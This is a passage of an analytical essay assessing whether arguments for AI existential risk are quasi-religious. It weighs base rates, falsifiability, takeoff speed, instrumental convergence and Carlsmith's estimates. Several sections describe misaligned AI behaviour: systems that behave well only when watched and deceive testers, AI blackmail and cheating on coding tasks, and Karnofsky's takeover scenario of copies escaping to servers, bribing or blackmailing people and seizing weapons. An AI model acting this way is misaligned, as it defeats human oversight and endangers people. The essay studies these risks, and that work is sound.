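The best version of the critics' argument relies on the track record of doomsday predictions, not on anyone's motives. People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and it hasn't ended. The preacher William Miller calculated from the Bible that Christ would return by 1844, and Hughes names the Seventh-day Adventists and the Jehovah's Witnesses among the groups that outlived failed dates. Suppose that 200 such predictions have failed and none has come true. A standard rule of thumb is to add one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts, which gives the next prediction a chance of 1 in 202, or about 0.5 percent. A critic may argue that any estimate needs a starting point, and that this record justifies a low one.

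But the result depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. Warnings about AI also belong with technical warnings. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals. The warning was right, and people averted the worst of the damage because they acted on it. Anyone who checked only whether the disaster happened would wrongly count the warning as a failed prophecy.

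Other technical warnings are harder to judge. In 1983 scientists warned of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. That prediction remains untested because there has been no large nuclear war. Some technical warnings were wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famine on that scale did not occur.

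People can get almost any starting probability by choosing a suitable reference class, so it is more useful to ask why particular predictions failed or succeeded. Miller took his date from a text that had no causal connection to the future. Molina and Rowland relied on chemistry that others could repeat in a laboratory. Warnings about superintelligence fall between the two, because researchers can check some of the reasoning but have no superintelligence to examine. A fair starting probability is therefore well above Miller's but below that of a warning based on established chemistry.

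Survivorship bias also complicates the record. Nobody would be left to write down a correct prediction of human extinction, so historians can only find failed ones, however high the risk was. Those failures therefore don't show that extinction can't happen.

The survivorship argument helps the pessimists less than it may seem to. Most religious prophecies describe events that survivors would notice, as people would have noticed and recorded the return of Christ in 1844, so the failures of those prophecies are real failures. Hughes observes that even Ragnarök, the Norse end of the world, leaves a few gods and humans alive, and that the idea of an end with nothing after it became popular only in more secular times. Survivorship also doesn't supply any evidence of danger. Scientists can get that evidence for asteroids from rocks and from the extinction of other species, but AI has left no such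 record. For asteroids, a chapter on evolution in the volume edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic estimates that impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs have probably happened only two or three times in half a billion years.

### How much should the resemblance count?

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference the resemblance could make. Suppose that 10 percent of warnings like the one about AI are true. Suppose also that 40 percent of the true warnings resemble a religious apocalypse, and that 80 percent of the false ones do, so the resemblance is twice as likely if the warning is false. Out of 1,000 warnings, 100 are true, and 40 of these resemble an apocalypse. Of the 900 false ones, 720 do. A warning that resembles an apocalypse therefore has this chance of being true:

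40 / (40 + 720) = 40 / 760 ≈ 5.3 percent

So the resemblance roughly halves the probability. Now suppose researchers study how AI systems learn their aims and get a result that is ten times as likely if the warning is true. The odds that it is true would rise from 1:18 to 10:18, a probability of about 36 percent. If the result were instead ten times as likely if the warning is false, the odds would fall to 1:180, or about 0.6 percent. Direct evidence about the mechanism can easily matter more than the resemblance, in either direction. Carlsmith illustrates the general point with his own name. Most people aren't called Joe, but that hardly matters once he has introduced himself, because the introduction is much stronger evidence of his name.

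The calculation can go wrong in two ways. A critic who chose 10 percent as the starting figure because religious prophecies have failed would be counting the resemblance twice. The final multiplication also assumes that the experimental result and the resemblance are independent pieces of evidence, which they often aren't. Someone who hears that a bookkeeper drinks has reason to doubt the accounts, but can disregard the drinking after adding up the columns. Similarly, the resemblance to religion suggests that people may have reasoned badly, and it matters less once someone has checked their reasoning. Nobody can yet check all of the reasoning about superintelligence, so some suspicion can reasonably remain.

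Nobody has measured the ratio that the example sets at two, and for many features it is probably close to one. *Culture and the Credibility of Catastrophe*, Rayner's abstract for a conference on global catastrophic risks, lists typical features of prophecies of doom, such as a force greater than humanity and a demand that people mend their ways. Rayner says modern warnings that claim a scientific basis keep these features. A true warning about an asteroid or a pandemic would have them too, since it would describe a force that threatens everyone and call for action. Features that a true warning doesn't need, such as a date taken from scripture or a reward reserved for the faithful, are better grounds for suspicion.

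Andreessen's comparison doesn't make this distinction. In his a16z essay, he copies Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserts AI terms in square brackets. To make the definition fit, he has to treat a ban on AI as the "new, purified world" that believers expect. The part about a coming transformation that changes everything fits easily, but it fits his own essay just as well, since he writes that AI may save the world and that developing it is a moral obligation.

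### What would prove the prediction wrong?

In his a16z essay, Andreessen also calls the fear of AI unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says the usual answer is only that nobody can prove the disaster won't happen. If that were the only answer, he would be right to reject it, because it would support a fear of anything.

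His last question is the most useful, because people who worry about AI should be able to say what would worry them more. Within months of his essay, leading AI companies began publishing lists of dangerous abilities that would trigger stricter precautions. Andreessen's own reason for confidence is harder to test. He compares AI to a toaster and says it cannot want anything because it isn't alive, but a chess program isn't alive either and still finds moves that defeat its opponent.

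Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the objection more carefully. They run Mechanize, an AI company, and are replying to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof, which they say would be unreasonable. They ask what the theory predicts about earlier and weaker systems, and say that if it predicts nothing about them, it is in practice unfalsifiable. They call the book's method theological because it relies on parables and long chains of abstract reasoning about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist. (A belief that the Earth is flat wouldn't qualify, they explain, since it at least starts from observation.)

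The reply is that extinction is only the last step in the argument, and researchers can test many of the earlier ones. These include the claims that training may give a system aims its developers didn't intend, that a capable system may behave well only when it suspects a test, and that safety methods that work on weak systems may fail on stronger ones. The case for catastrophe would weaken if each new generation of systems kept to its intended aims even when it couldn't detect a test. Experiments on current systems already address some of these claims.

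Barnett and colleagues themselves treat the theory as testable when they argue against it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI systems that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is recognizably human, and that millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting. These would be reasons to think the theory false only if it made predictions they could contradict. Their better complaint is about how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence, because they reinterpret the theory after each surprise.

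Barnett and colleagues also disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about the final step. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to win, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues expect many stages in between, and give Microsoft as an example of something that nobody can easily shut down but that can't take over the world. If Yudkowsky and Soares held that no evidence from weaker systems could count, their prediction would be untestable until it was too late. It might still be true, but nobody would have good grounds for the near-certainty in their title.

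Scientists face a milder version of this difficulty with nuclear winter. They can't burn a hundred cities to test the prediction, but they can measure how high smoke from large wildfires rises and how much volcanic eruptions cool the Earth. These results make the whole prediction more or less likely but don't settle it.

Public arguments about AI seem to depend on claims that evidence could address. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests reached on the Lex Fridman podcast, 209 of them about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists about that risk differed mainly over causes and forecasts, and much less over values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast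 its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

The study covers only what guests said on one podcast, and Koçak and colleagues don't judge whether any of it is true. Some of the reasoning would also be hard to test by experiment, such as Yampolskiy's comparison of permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. But disputes over how fast abilities grow, unlike most disputes in theology, will become easier to settle as time passes.

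### Hughes on millennial bias

The religious comparison can still be useful. Hughes treats it as a way for people to check their own judgment. He thinks almost anyone who considers catastrophic risks will be drawn to millennial thinking, and he warns of four biases. Utopians are too hopeful, and apocalyptics are too gloomy. Fatalists think nothing people do can change the outcome, and messianists think a particular person, group or project has a unique role in bringing about salvation.

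Hughes accepts that such judgments are sometimes right. He considers the fear during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 entirely warranted, and notes that humanity would be helpless against a burst of gamma rays from colliding stars. He recommends that people ask whether they are ignoring analyses that would undermine their reaction. Alignment researchers could use his list of biases to check their own reactions. Someone who thinks that only their own laboratory can be trusted to build superintelligence should consider whether messianism is affecting their judgment. Someone who dismisses politics as hopeless should consider all four biases, since Hughes thinks each leads people to underrate collective action.

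Hughes's evidence comes from historical examples, and he doesn't measure how common the biases are or how strongly they affect decisions. The examples suggest that apocalyptic fear can move priorities in either direction. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that old software that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Some Christians saw this as a sign of the end times, and some secular people bought generators and guns. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new systems, and the date passed quietly. Hughes counts this as a success that millennial anxiety helped bring about, though he accepts that people still dispute how much of the spending was necessary.

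Hughes is more critical of American spending on bioterrorism from the 1990s onwards. Public health advocates had warned that the money would do far more good against emerging infectious diseases. He thinks that apocalyptic fear, along with the influence of neoconservatives and biotechnology lobbies, arguably distorted public health priorities. But he adds, in a piece published twelve years before the Covid-19 pandemic, that the opposite may also be true, and that people may have feared new plagues too little to force governments to prepare for them.

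## Which alignment arguments need an all-powerful AI?

Superintelligence sounds most like a god when people describe its power. Many critics suspect that the case for fearing it depends on an omnipotence assumption, the premise that an AI could do almost anything, regardless of physical limits or human resistance. If they are right, the case is flawed even without religious language. We can test this by asking what an AI would have to be able to do for each claim in the case to be true.

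An AI could win a conflict without being all-powerful. A good chess program beats every human player by playing better under the same rules, but it can't win with only a king and a bishop against a lone king, because checkmate is impossible with those pieces. To take over from humanity, an AI would likewise need an advantage over the people who resisted it and any machines on their side. The advantage needed may be very large, but it is finite, and evidence about the AI and its opponents can make it more or less plausible that the AI has it.

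### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) sets out the argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) before criticizing it. The argument begins with an AI that can improve itself and soon far exceeds human intelligence. Bostrom calls this a fast takeoff if it happens within minutes, hours or days, and a moderate one if it takes months or years. He thinks that at such speeds a single project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. The AI could then become the only decision-maker at the global level.

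Bostrom uses two further claims to predict what the AI would do. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent AI might have almost any goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with many different goals have reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. An AI with the wrong goal would therefore tend to take things that people need, unless someone had prevented it.

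In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) worry about machines "smarter than any living human, smarter than humanity collectively". They argue that developers grow an AI through training rather than design its motives, and that training leaves it with drives nobody chose. In their view, those drives would almost certainly not include caring about people, so an AI that could outthink humanity would defeat it and rearrange the world for its own purposes. As Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking, "we die as a side effect". They expect everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

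These two arguments combine eight claims that require very different abilities:

| Claim | What the AI must be able to do | What remains if the AI is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and goals can vary independently | Pursue a goal | The whole claim |
| Many goals favour acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown | Plan well enough to see that both are useful | The incentive, with less ability to act on it |
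| Training can instil unintended goals | Learn | The whole claim |
| A system may behave well only while observed | Guess when people are watching, and have a reason to hide | The problem, wherever tests are weak enough to fool |
| AI improves itself rapidly | Do AI research with few bottlenecks | Slower improvement, which leaves more time to respond |
| One AI gains a decisive strategic advantage | Overcome all its opponents, including other AI systems | Serious harm without world domination |
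| People get only one chance to align it | Permanently prevent anyone from correcting it | Costly failures that people can learn from |
| Extinction is nearly certain | Leave no survivors anywhere | Some risk of extinction, which needs its own estimate |

### Goals and the pursuit of power

The orthogonality argument applies even to AIs with very little ability. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty, even if it learns exactly what people mean by "ought".

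The orthogonality thesis is also weaker than it may sound. Bostrom claimed only that nearly any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with any goal. Carlsmith points out that intelligence and good goals might tend to go together in practice. The thesis is therefore a reason not to assume that an intelligent AI will be kind, but it gives us no reason to expect cruelty.

Instrumental convergence needs an agent that plans, but the agent can be quite weak. If someone switches off a delivery robot halfway, it can't deliver whatever it is carrying, so staying on helps with almost any delivery. The dispute is over how much follows from this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will therefore seek power, and that many will seek so much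 power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that anyone has shown that AI would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The example shows that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. It is less reassuring about AI, because Thorstad's restraint comes from values he already has, and alignment researchers are still trying to find out whether an AI would have them.

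Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known result in 2021, which they reached by counting possible goals. Imagine a program that can either shut down or enter a building with two rooms and stay in whichever it prefers. It can rank the three outcomes in six ways, and shutdown comes first in two of them. In the other four, the program does better by staying on. With nine rooms, shutdown comes first in a tenth of the rankings. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that states that leave more options open are better under most ways of assigning rewards.

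The theorem describes an agent that always finds the best plan, which no real system does. But the agent has no unusual power over its surroundings, and the example has just three outcomes. The theorem therefore idealizes how well the agent chooses without assuming that it is all-powerful.

The argument's weakness is that it relies on counting states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and the building has nine rooms, a Dreamland state comes first in 100 out of every 109 rankings, or about 92 percent. By the same reasoning, most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland. Either this gives engineers an easy solution, or a sophisticated agent would regard all the Dreamland states as much the same, in which case the number of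 states is a poor guide to what it will do.

Thorstad also points out that training doesn't pick goals at random. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rankings of those four outcomes put a crime first, but that doesn't mean he became someone who helps by luck. The goals that a particular kind of training tends to produce are what matter, and the theorem doesn't model training.

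The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He finds an important "kernel of truth" in the instrumental convergence thesis and shows that power is a convergent goal under several formal definitions of power. But in many situations, none of an agent's options gives it clearly more power than the others, so the thesis doesn't help predict what it will do. That seems right, since instrumental convergence explains why a system with a bad goal could be dangerous but doesn't show that the system will have a bad goal or how it will act in a particular situation.

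### Would a clever AI misunderstand us?

Training can give very simple systems unintended goals. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed water. This was the wrong reward, because the agent earned it by putting a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when it reached a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Its reward was reasonable, but it had learned a goal that matched the reward only in the places where it trained.

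These failures fall far short of a goal of disempowering humanity. Thorstad notes that a system that valued green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. To be catastrophic, an AI would have to give far too little weight to people losing control, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed the loss. He thinks training on a wide range of situations makes such large errors less likely. Soares expects strange drives to become more dangerous as systems get smarter. Neither prediction depends on an AI having unlimited power, and experiments on current systems provide evidence about both.

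Andreessen and others object that the feared AI is a contradiction because it is capable enough to destroy the world but too limited to understand an instruction. They usually direct this objection at a thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI commented that the paperclip argument depends on the AI "being so dumb" that it doesn't see that nobody really wants this.

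The objection works against an AI that misunderstands an order and follows it too literally. But knowing what people want is different from being motivated to do it. A fraudster who empties a pensioner's bank account knows that she wants to keep her savings, and understanding her better would make him more dangerous. Similarly, an AI could fully understand an instruction and use that understanding to predict what people will do, while pursuing a different goal that its training instilled.

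The paperclip example was originally about motives of this kind. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Intro to AI risk that has been successful at Meta* quotes a historical note explaining that many people wrongly took it to be about an AI instructed to make paperclips. Some writers now say "squiggle maximizer" instead, to make clear that nobody asked for the goal.

Thorstad makes a stronger version of the objection. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked whether it would infect all living humans. It refused and said that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. This disaster is much less likely with language models because developers can use the model's own grasp of morality when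 they train it, whereas Russell's AI takes its goal from a crude formula.

But GPT-4o's answer shows only that the model knew what to say. A system that understood people well but had bad motives would give the same answer, so developers need evidence of how systems act, especially when a system has something to gain by acting badly. Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, avoids the problem by describing AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". The dispute is over whether people can control a system that understands them better than they understand it.

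A system that behaves well only while observed would make such evidence hard to get. Carlsmith describes this as a fairly specific behaviour, in which the system must care about what happens after the test, expect to gain from release, and deceive the testers without getting caught. It might also keep behaving well for a long time after release, until some other disruption made seizing power worth the risk. All this takes strategic ability, but how much depends on how good the testers and their tests are, so even a mediocre deceiver can pass a poor test.

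### How fast could AI improve itself?

Bostrom's argument relies much more heavily on exceptional ability once the AI starts to redesign itself. He expresses the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Suppose the system does the work itself, so that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to *I*, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, effort and recalcitrance cancel out, and intelligence grows at a constant rate. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to *I*² and approaches infinity within a finite time. In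 Bostrom's version of this last case, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

No physical quantity becomes infinite, so this model must fail at some point. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model of world population that fitted past growth and projected an infinite number of people by 2026, but the population began to level off instead.

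Bostrom appealed to Moore's law to support the claim that recalcitrance falls, assuming that computers had doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant. Research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going by spending far more money and labour. He also doubts that intelligence keeps pace with hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

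A system can also keep improving forever without becoming much more intelligent. The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes this point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and gains 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125 and so on, it never gets beyond 2. Bottlenecks can limit progress too. Thorstad explains that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. For AI, the slow part might be mining materials, building chip factories or supplying electricity.

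These objections make Bostrom's fastest scenarios look poorly supported, but they don't rule out an intelligence explosion. Diminishing returns slow progress only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to offset them. Developers can copy AI researchers, so their number could grow along with their ability. If total effort grew as *I*² and recalcitrance as the square root of *I*, the rate of improvement would be proportional to *I*^1.5, and growth would still be explosive even though each improvement was harder than the last. Thorstad's historical figures describe research by people, so we can't infer from them how quickly effort will grow when AI does the research.

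His conclusion also allows for a great deal of progress. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that we have good reason to expect it to become orders of magnitude more intelligent soon afterwards. An AI that takes five years to go from the level of the best human researchers to well above it doesn't fit his description of a singularity, but it could still be very hard to control.

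### What would a decisive advantage take?

Being more intelligent doesn't automatically give one group power over another. Some people argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are smarter, and that AI could come to control humans in the same way. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but notes that chimpanzees are much smarter than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. People can also shape the AI systems they build and decide what those systems have access to, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

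How large a lead an AI would need depends on its opponents. Yann LeCun, one of the podcast guests in the study by Koçak and colleagues, expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Thorstad makes a similar argument about slower growth, which would give rivals time to compete for power and people time to react. If many systems are roughly equal, an AI could be far smarter than every human and still have no decisive advantage. This is why Bostrom's argument depends so much on a fast takeoff.

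Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the relative nature of the danger as a gap:

*G* = *C*_AI − *C*_control

*C*_AI stands for what AI systems can do that matters in the world, and *C*_control for people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, so the formula is only shorthand. But it shows that a fairly limited system can be dangerous if poorly controlled, and that a very capable one may be safe if well controlled.

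Physical experiments limit how quickly an AI could build up an advantage. Better reasoning may make a drug trial more likely to succeed, but a trial that has to follow patients for five years still takes five years. Amodei imagines an AI that can order materials and direct experiments, so people or machines still have to carry them out. Carlsmith likewise expects an AI that wanted new weapons or hardware to need laboratories, workers and time. Simulation could replace some experiments, but only where scientists understand the subject well enough to simulate it accurately.

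Computation has ultimate limits too, though most are too remote to matter here. Vinding's *The future of growth* cites physicist Lawrence Krauss's estimate that Moore's law must end in less than 400 years, even on generous assumptions such as expansion at the speed of light. Practical limits come much sooner. Thorstad notes that the best chips already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing them more tightly creates problems of heat and cost. An AI that needs large data centres also depends on buildings and power lines that its opponents can find and disconnect, at least until it can run elsewhere.

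Unpredictability is a different kind of limit, because more intelligence helps with it only slowly. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. To forecast ten days further ahead with the same accuracy, a meteorologist would need measurements 32 times as precise. Thorstad cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in weather prediction. People are also hard to predict. In a podcast interview, Marc Andreessen argues that the "messy reality of 8 billion people" will make change slower than either utopians or doomers expect, according to the hosts' summary in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026).

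Together, these limits rule out an AI that could come up with a perfect plan and new weapons after an afternoon of thinking, but an AI could still gain a decisive advantage. Its opponents would face the same laws of physics and the same uncertain future, and even if it couldn't foresee events, it could react to them faster than people do.

### Only one chance?

The LessWrong post *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that alignment has to work the first time with the example of Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe launched in 1992. Three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, engineers lost contact. The best guess is that a valve leaked during the eleven-month flight, fuel and oxidizer vapours built up in the pipes, and the engine exploded when it restarted. The engineers had worked on the mission for years, but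 they couldn't reach the probe to repair it.

The example shows why experts can fail at something they have prepared for carefully, but not that they had no way to learn. NASA had already learned a lot about spacecraft from earlier missions, and it later sent copies of most of Mars Observer's instruments to Mars on another probe. It lost Mars Observer permanently but could still explore Mars. A failed alignment attempt would be permanent for everyone only if the AI stopped people from ever correcting it, so the claim that we have only one chance depends on the claim about a decisive advantage.

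Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accuses Yudkowsky of equivocating between saying that people must succeed on the first "critical" try, the first where failure would be irreversible, and saying that experiments before that try can't teach them anything about alignment. A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes Christiano's reply that trial and error on earlier systems will teach researchers a lot about how to align later ones. Both he and Yudkowsky could be partly right, since researchers may learn a great deal from weaker systems and still find that the first very powerful one differs in an important way.

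How much researchers can learn depends on how long they have. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, guessed that takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work on near-human AI before it became obviously superintelligent. This is only one person's guess, but it shows how a modest change in the assumed speed can change the conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the field would use the time well. In *Resources for Chapter 11*, on their book's website, they call the field's current methods "An Alchemy, Not a Science".

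### Near-certain extinction

Extinction is a much stronger conclusion than loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilization, which some people may survive, and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may even prosper but no longer have any real influence over the future. Because people live all over the world in very different conditions, anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction has to explain why nobody would intervene in time and why no group would survive or adapt. Thorstad makes a similar point about nuclear war, noting growing agreement that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Forecasters disagree about how much harder it would be to survive an intelligent opponent.

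Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that people mostly discuss extinction from AI in vague terms and rarely trace the steps from current systems to the catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by arguing that someone who plays chess against a much better player can be sure of losing without knowing how. But that confidence comes from thousands of games under fixed rules, and nobody has a comparable record of contests between humanity and an AI. Some conflicts also favour the defender so strongly that a cleverer attacker still loses.

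Near-certainty also requires every step of an argument to be very likely. If an argument has five steps, each 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only 59 percent likely. To reach 95 percent, each step has to be about 99 percent likely. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that many developers will try to build superintelligence and that a single failure is enough. If ten developers each had an independent 20 percent chance of building a misaligned one, the chance that at least one of them would do so is 89 percent. This is a good reason to worry about racing, but it raises only the chance that someone builds a misaligned superintelligence. High confidence that it would then kill everyone comes close to assuming that no human or machine resistance could succeed.

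### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's report shows how much of the worry remains without a sudden takeoff or a single dominant AI. The systems he considers have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people. His argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

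| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 0.65 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 13.5% |
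| The problem grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 0.40 | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and asked readers not to rely much on it. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent without giving new figures for the six premises. A reader who now thinks such systems are 95 percent likely by 2070, but keeps Carlsmith's original figures for the other premises, would get about 7.5 percent.

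Multiplying probabilities like this can mislead. Carlsmith warns that people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the final estimate. They may also fail to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier premises were true. And a catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false, so the product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

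The AI's power matters most in the fifth premise. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith himself stresses how far that is from disempowering everyone. He thinks that people might contain even serious failures and respond with recalls, laws or international bans. Thorstad complains that he doesn't argue in enough detail that abilities such as hacking and persuasion could disempower humanity for good. A reader who agrees with Thorstad might lower the fifth figure from 0.40 to 0.10 and leave the rest alone:

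0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 1.3 percent

The risk of existential catastrophe falls by three-quarters, but the first four premises still give a 13.5 percent chance of very costly failures. On Carlsmith's original figures, that consists of a 5.4 percent chance of failures that disempower humanity and an 8.1 percent chance of failures that don't. The lower figure raises the latter to 12.2 percent. A reader who considers an AI takeover very unlikely, but accepts the rest of Carlsmith's figures, should therefore expect about a one-in-eight chance that misaligned AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 without taking over.

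## How could AI of limited power cause a catastrophe?

Carlsmith's figures don't show how failures that cost a trillion dollars would come about. Other writers have tried to explain this with bounded-capability threat models, which describe harms from an AI that has only abilities someone could list and, at least in principle, test for. Even with these limits, some of the models end in human extinction.

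### Many systems at human level

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, that AI systems could defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. He assumes each system can do whatever a person could do remotely from a computer. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever creates the first such system would have enough computing power to run a huge number of copies.

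He bases his estimate on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The amount of computation that went into training would then be enough for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work

and, since a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, for

10¹⁶ / (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million years of work.

The owner could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6 percent of the world's five billion working-age people. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could look for ways to fit more copies onto it.

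The number of copies depends on how much computation it takes to train a system compared with running it. Many newer systems do a lot of computation before they answer, and if each copy needed a hundred times as much as Karnofsky assumes, the total would fall to about three million. That is still more than the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrive within a year, or find useful work for them outside certain sectors. But it treats such large numbers as unnecessary for Karnofsky's conclusion.

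In Karnofsky's scenario, companies create the copies because they are profitable, and give them work throughout the economy, perhaps including operating robots and weapons. The systems mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity. To act against people, they first need somewhere to run where nobody can shut them down. They could bribe or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or make it look as if a company's servers were still doing the company's work. From there they could develop weapons or break into the computers that control existing ones. He thinks creating only a few systems wouldn't remove the danger, because a single one that escaped could pay for more copies of itself.

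Karnofsky sets aside the question of why AIs would turn against humanity and asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to do so. He rejects the idea that rival companies' systems would hold each other in check, because he thinks what matters is the total strength of AIs compared with people. But that total matters only if the AIs take the same side. Copies of one system might, since they share whatever aims its training produced. Systems from competing companies have less in common, and some might help people catch the others.

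His assumption also limits only what each system can do alone. Together, the copies would still need a decisive strategic advantage. He has shown that AIs might gain one without being much more intelligent than people, which makes the danger less exotic. But the copies would collectively have to be just as powerful as Bostrom's superintelligence.

People could interrupt this plan at many points. Developers could test for hidden aims before release, engineers could close security holes, and companies that rent out servers could check who their large customers are. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky lists 39 projects he would like to see. They include training deliberately deceptive systems to learn how to detect deception, and stopping anyone from building "secret loyalties" into a system during training. Researchers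 can do both with existing systems.

### Doing well on the wrong measure

Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A political campaign can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that win the most votes, but it can't use the same method to help voters work out whether the candidate would be good for them. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argues that machine learning will widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. He assumes that AI systems are better than people at finding ways to reach a measurable target, and that society uses them widely.

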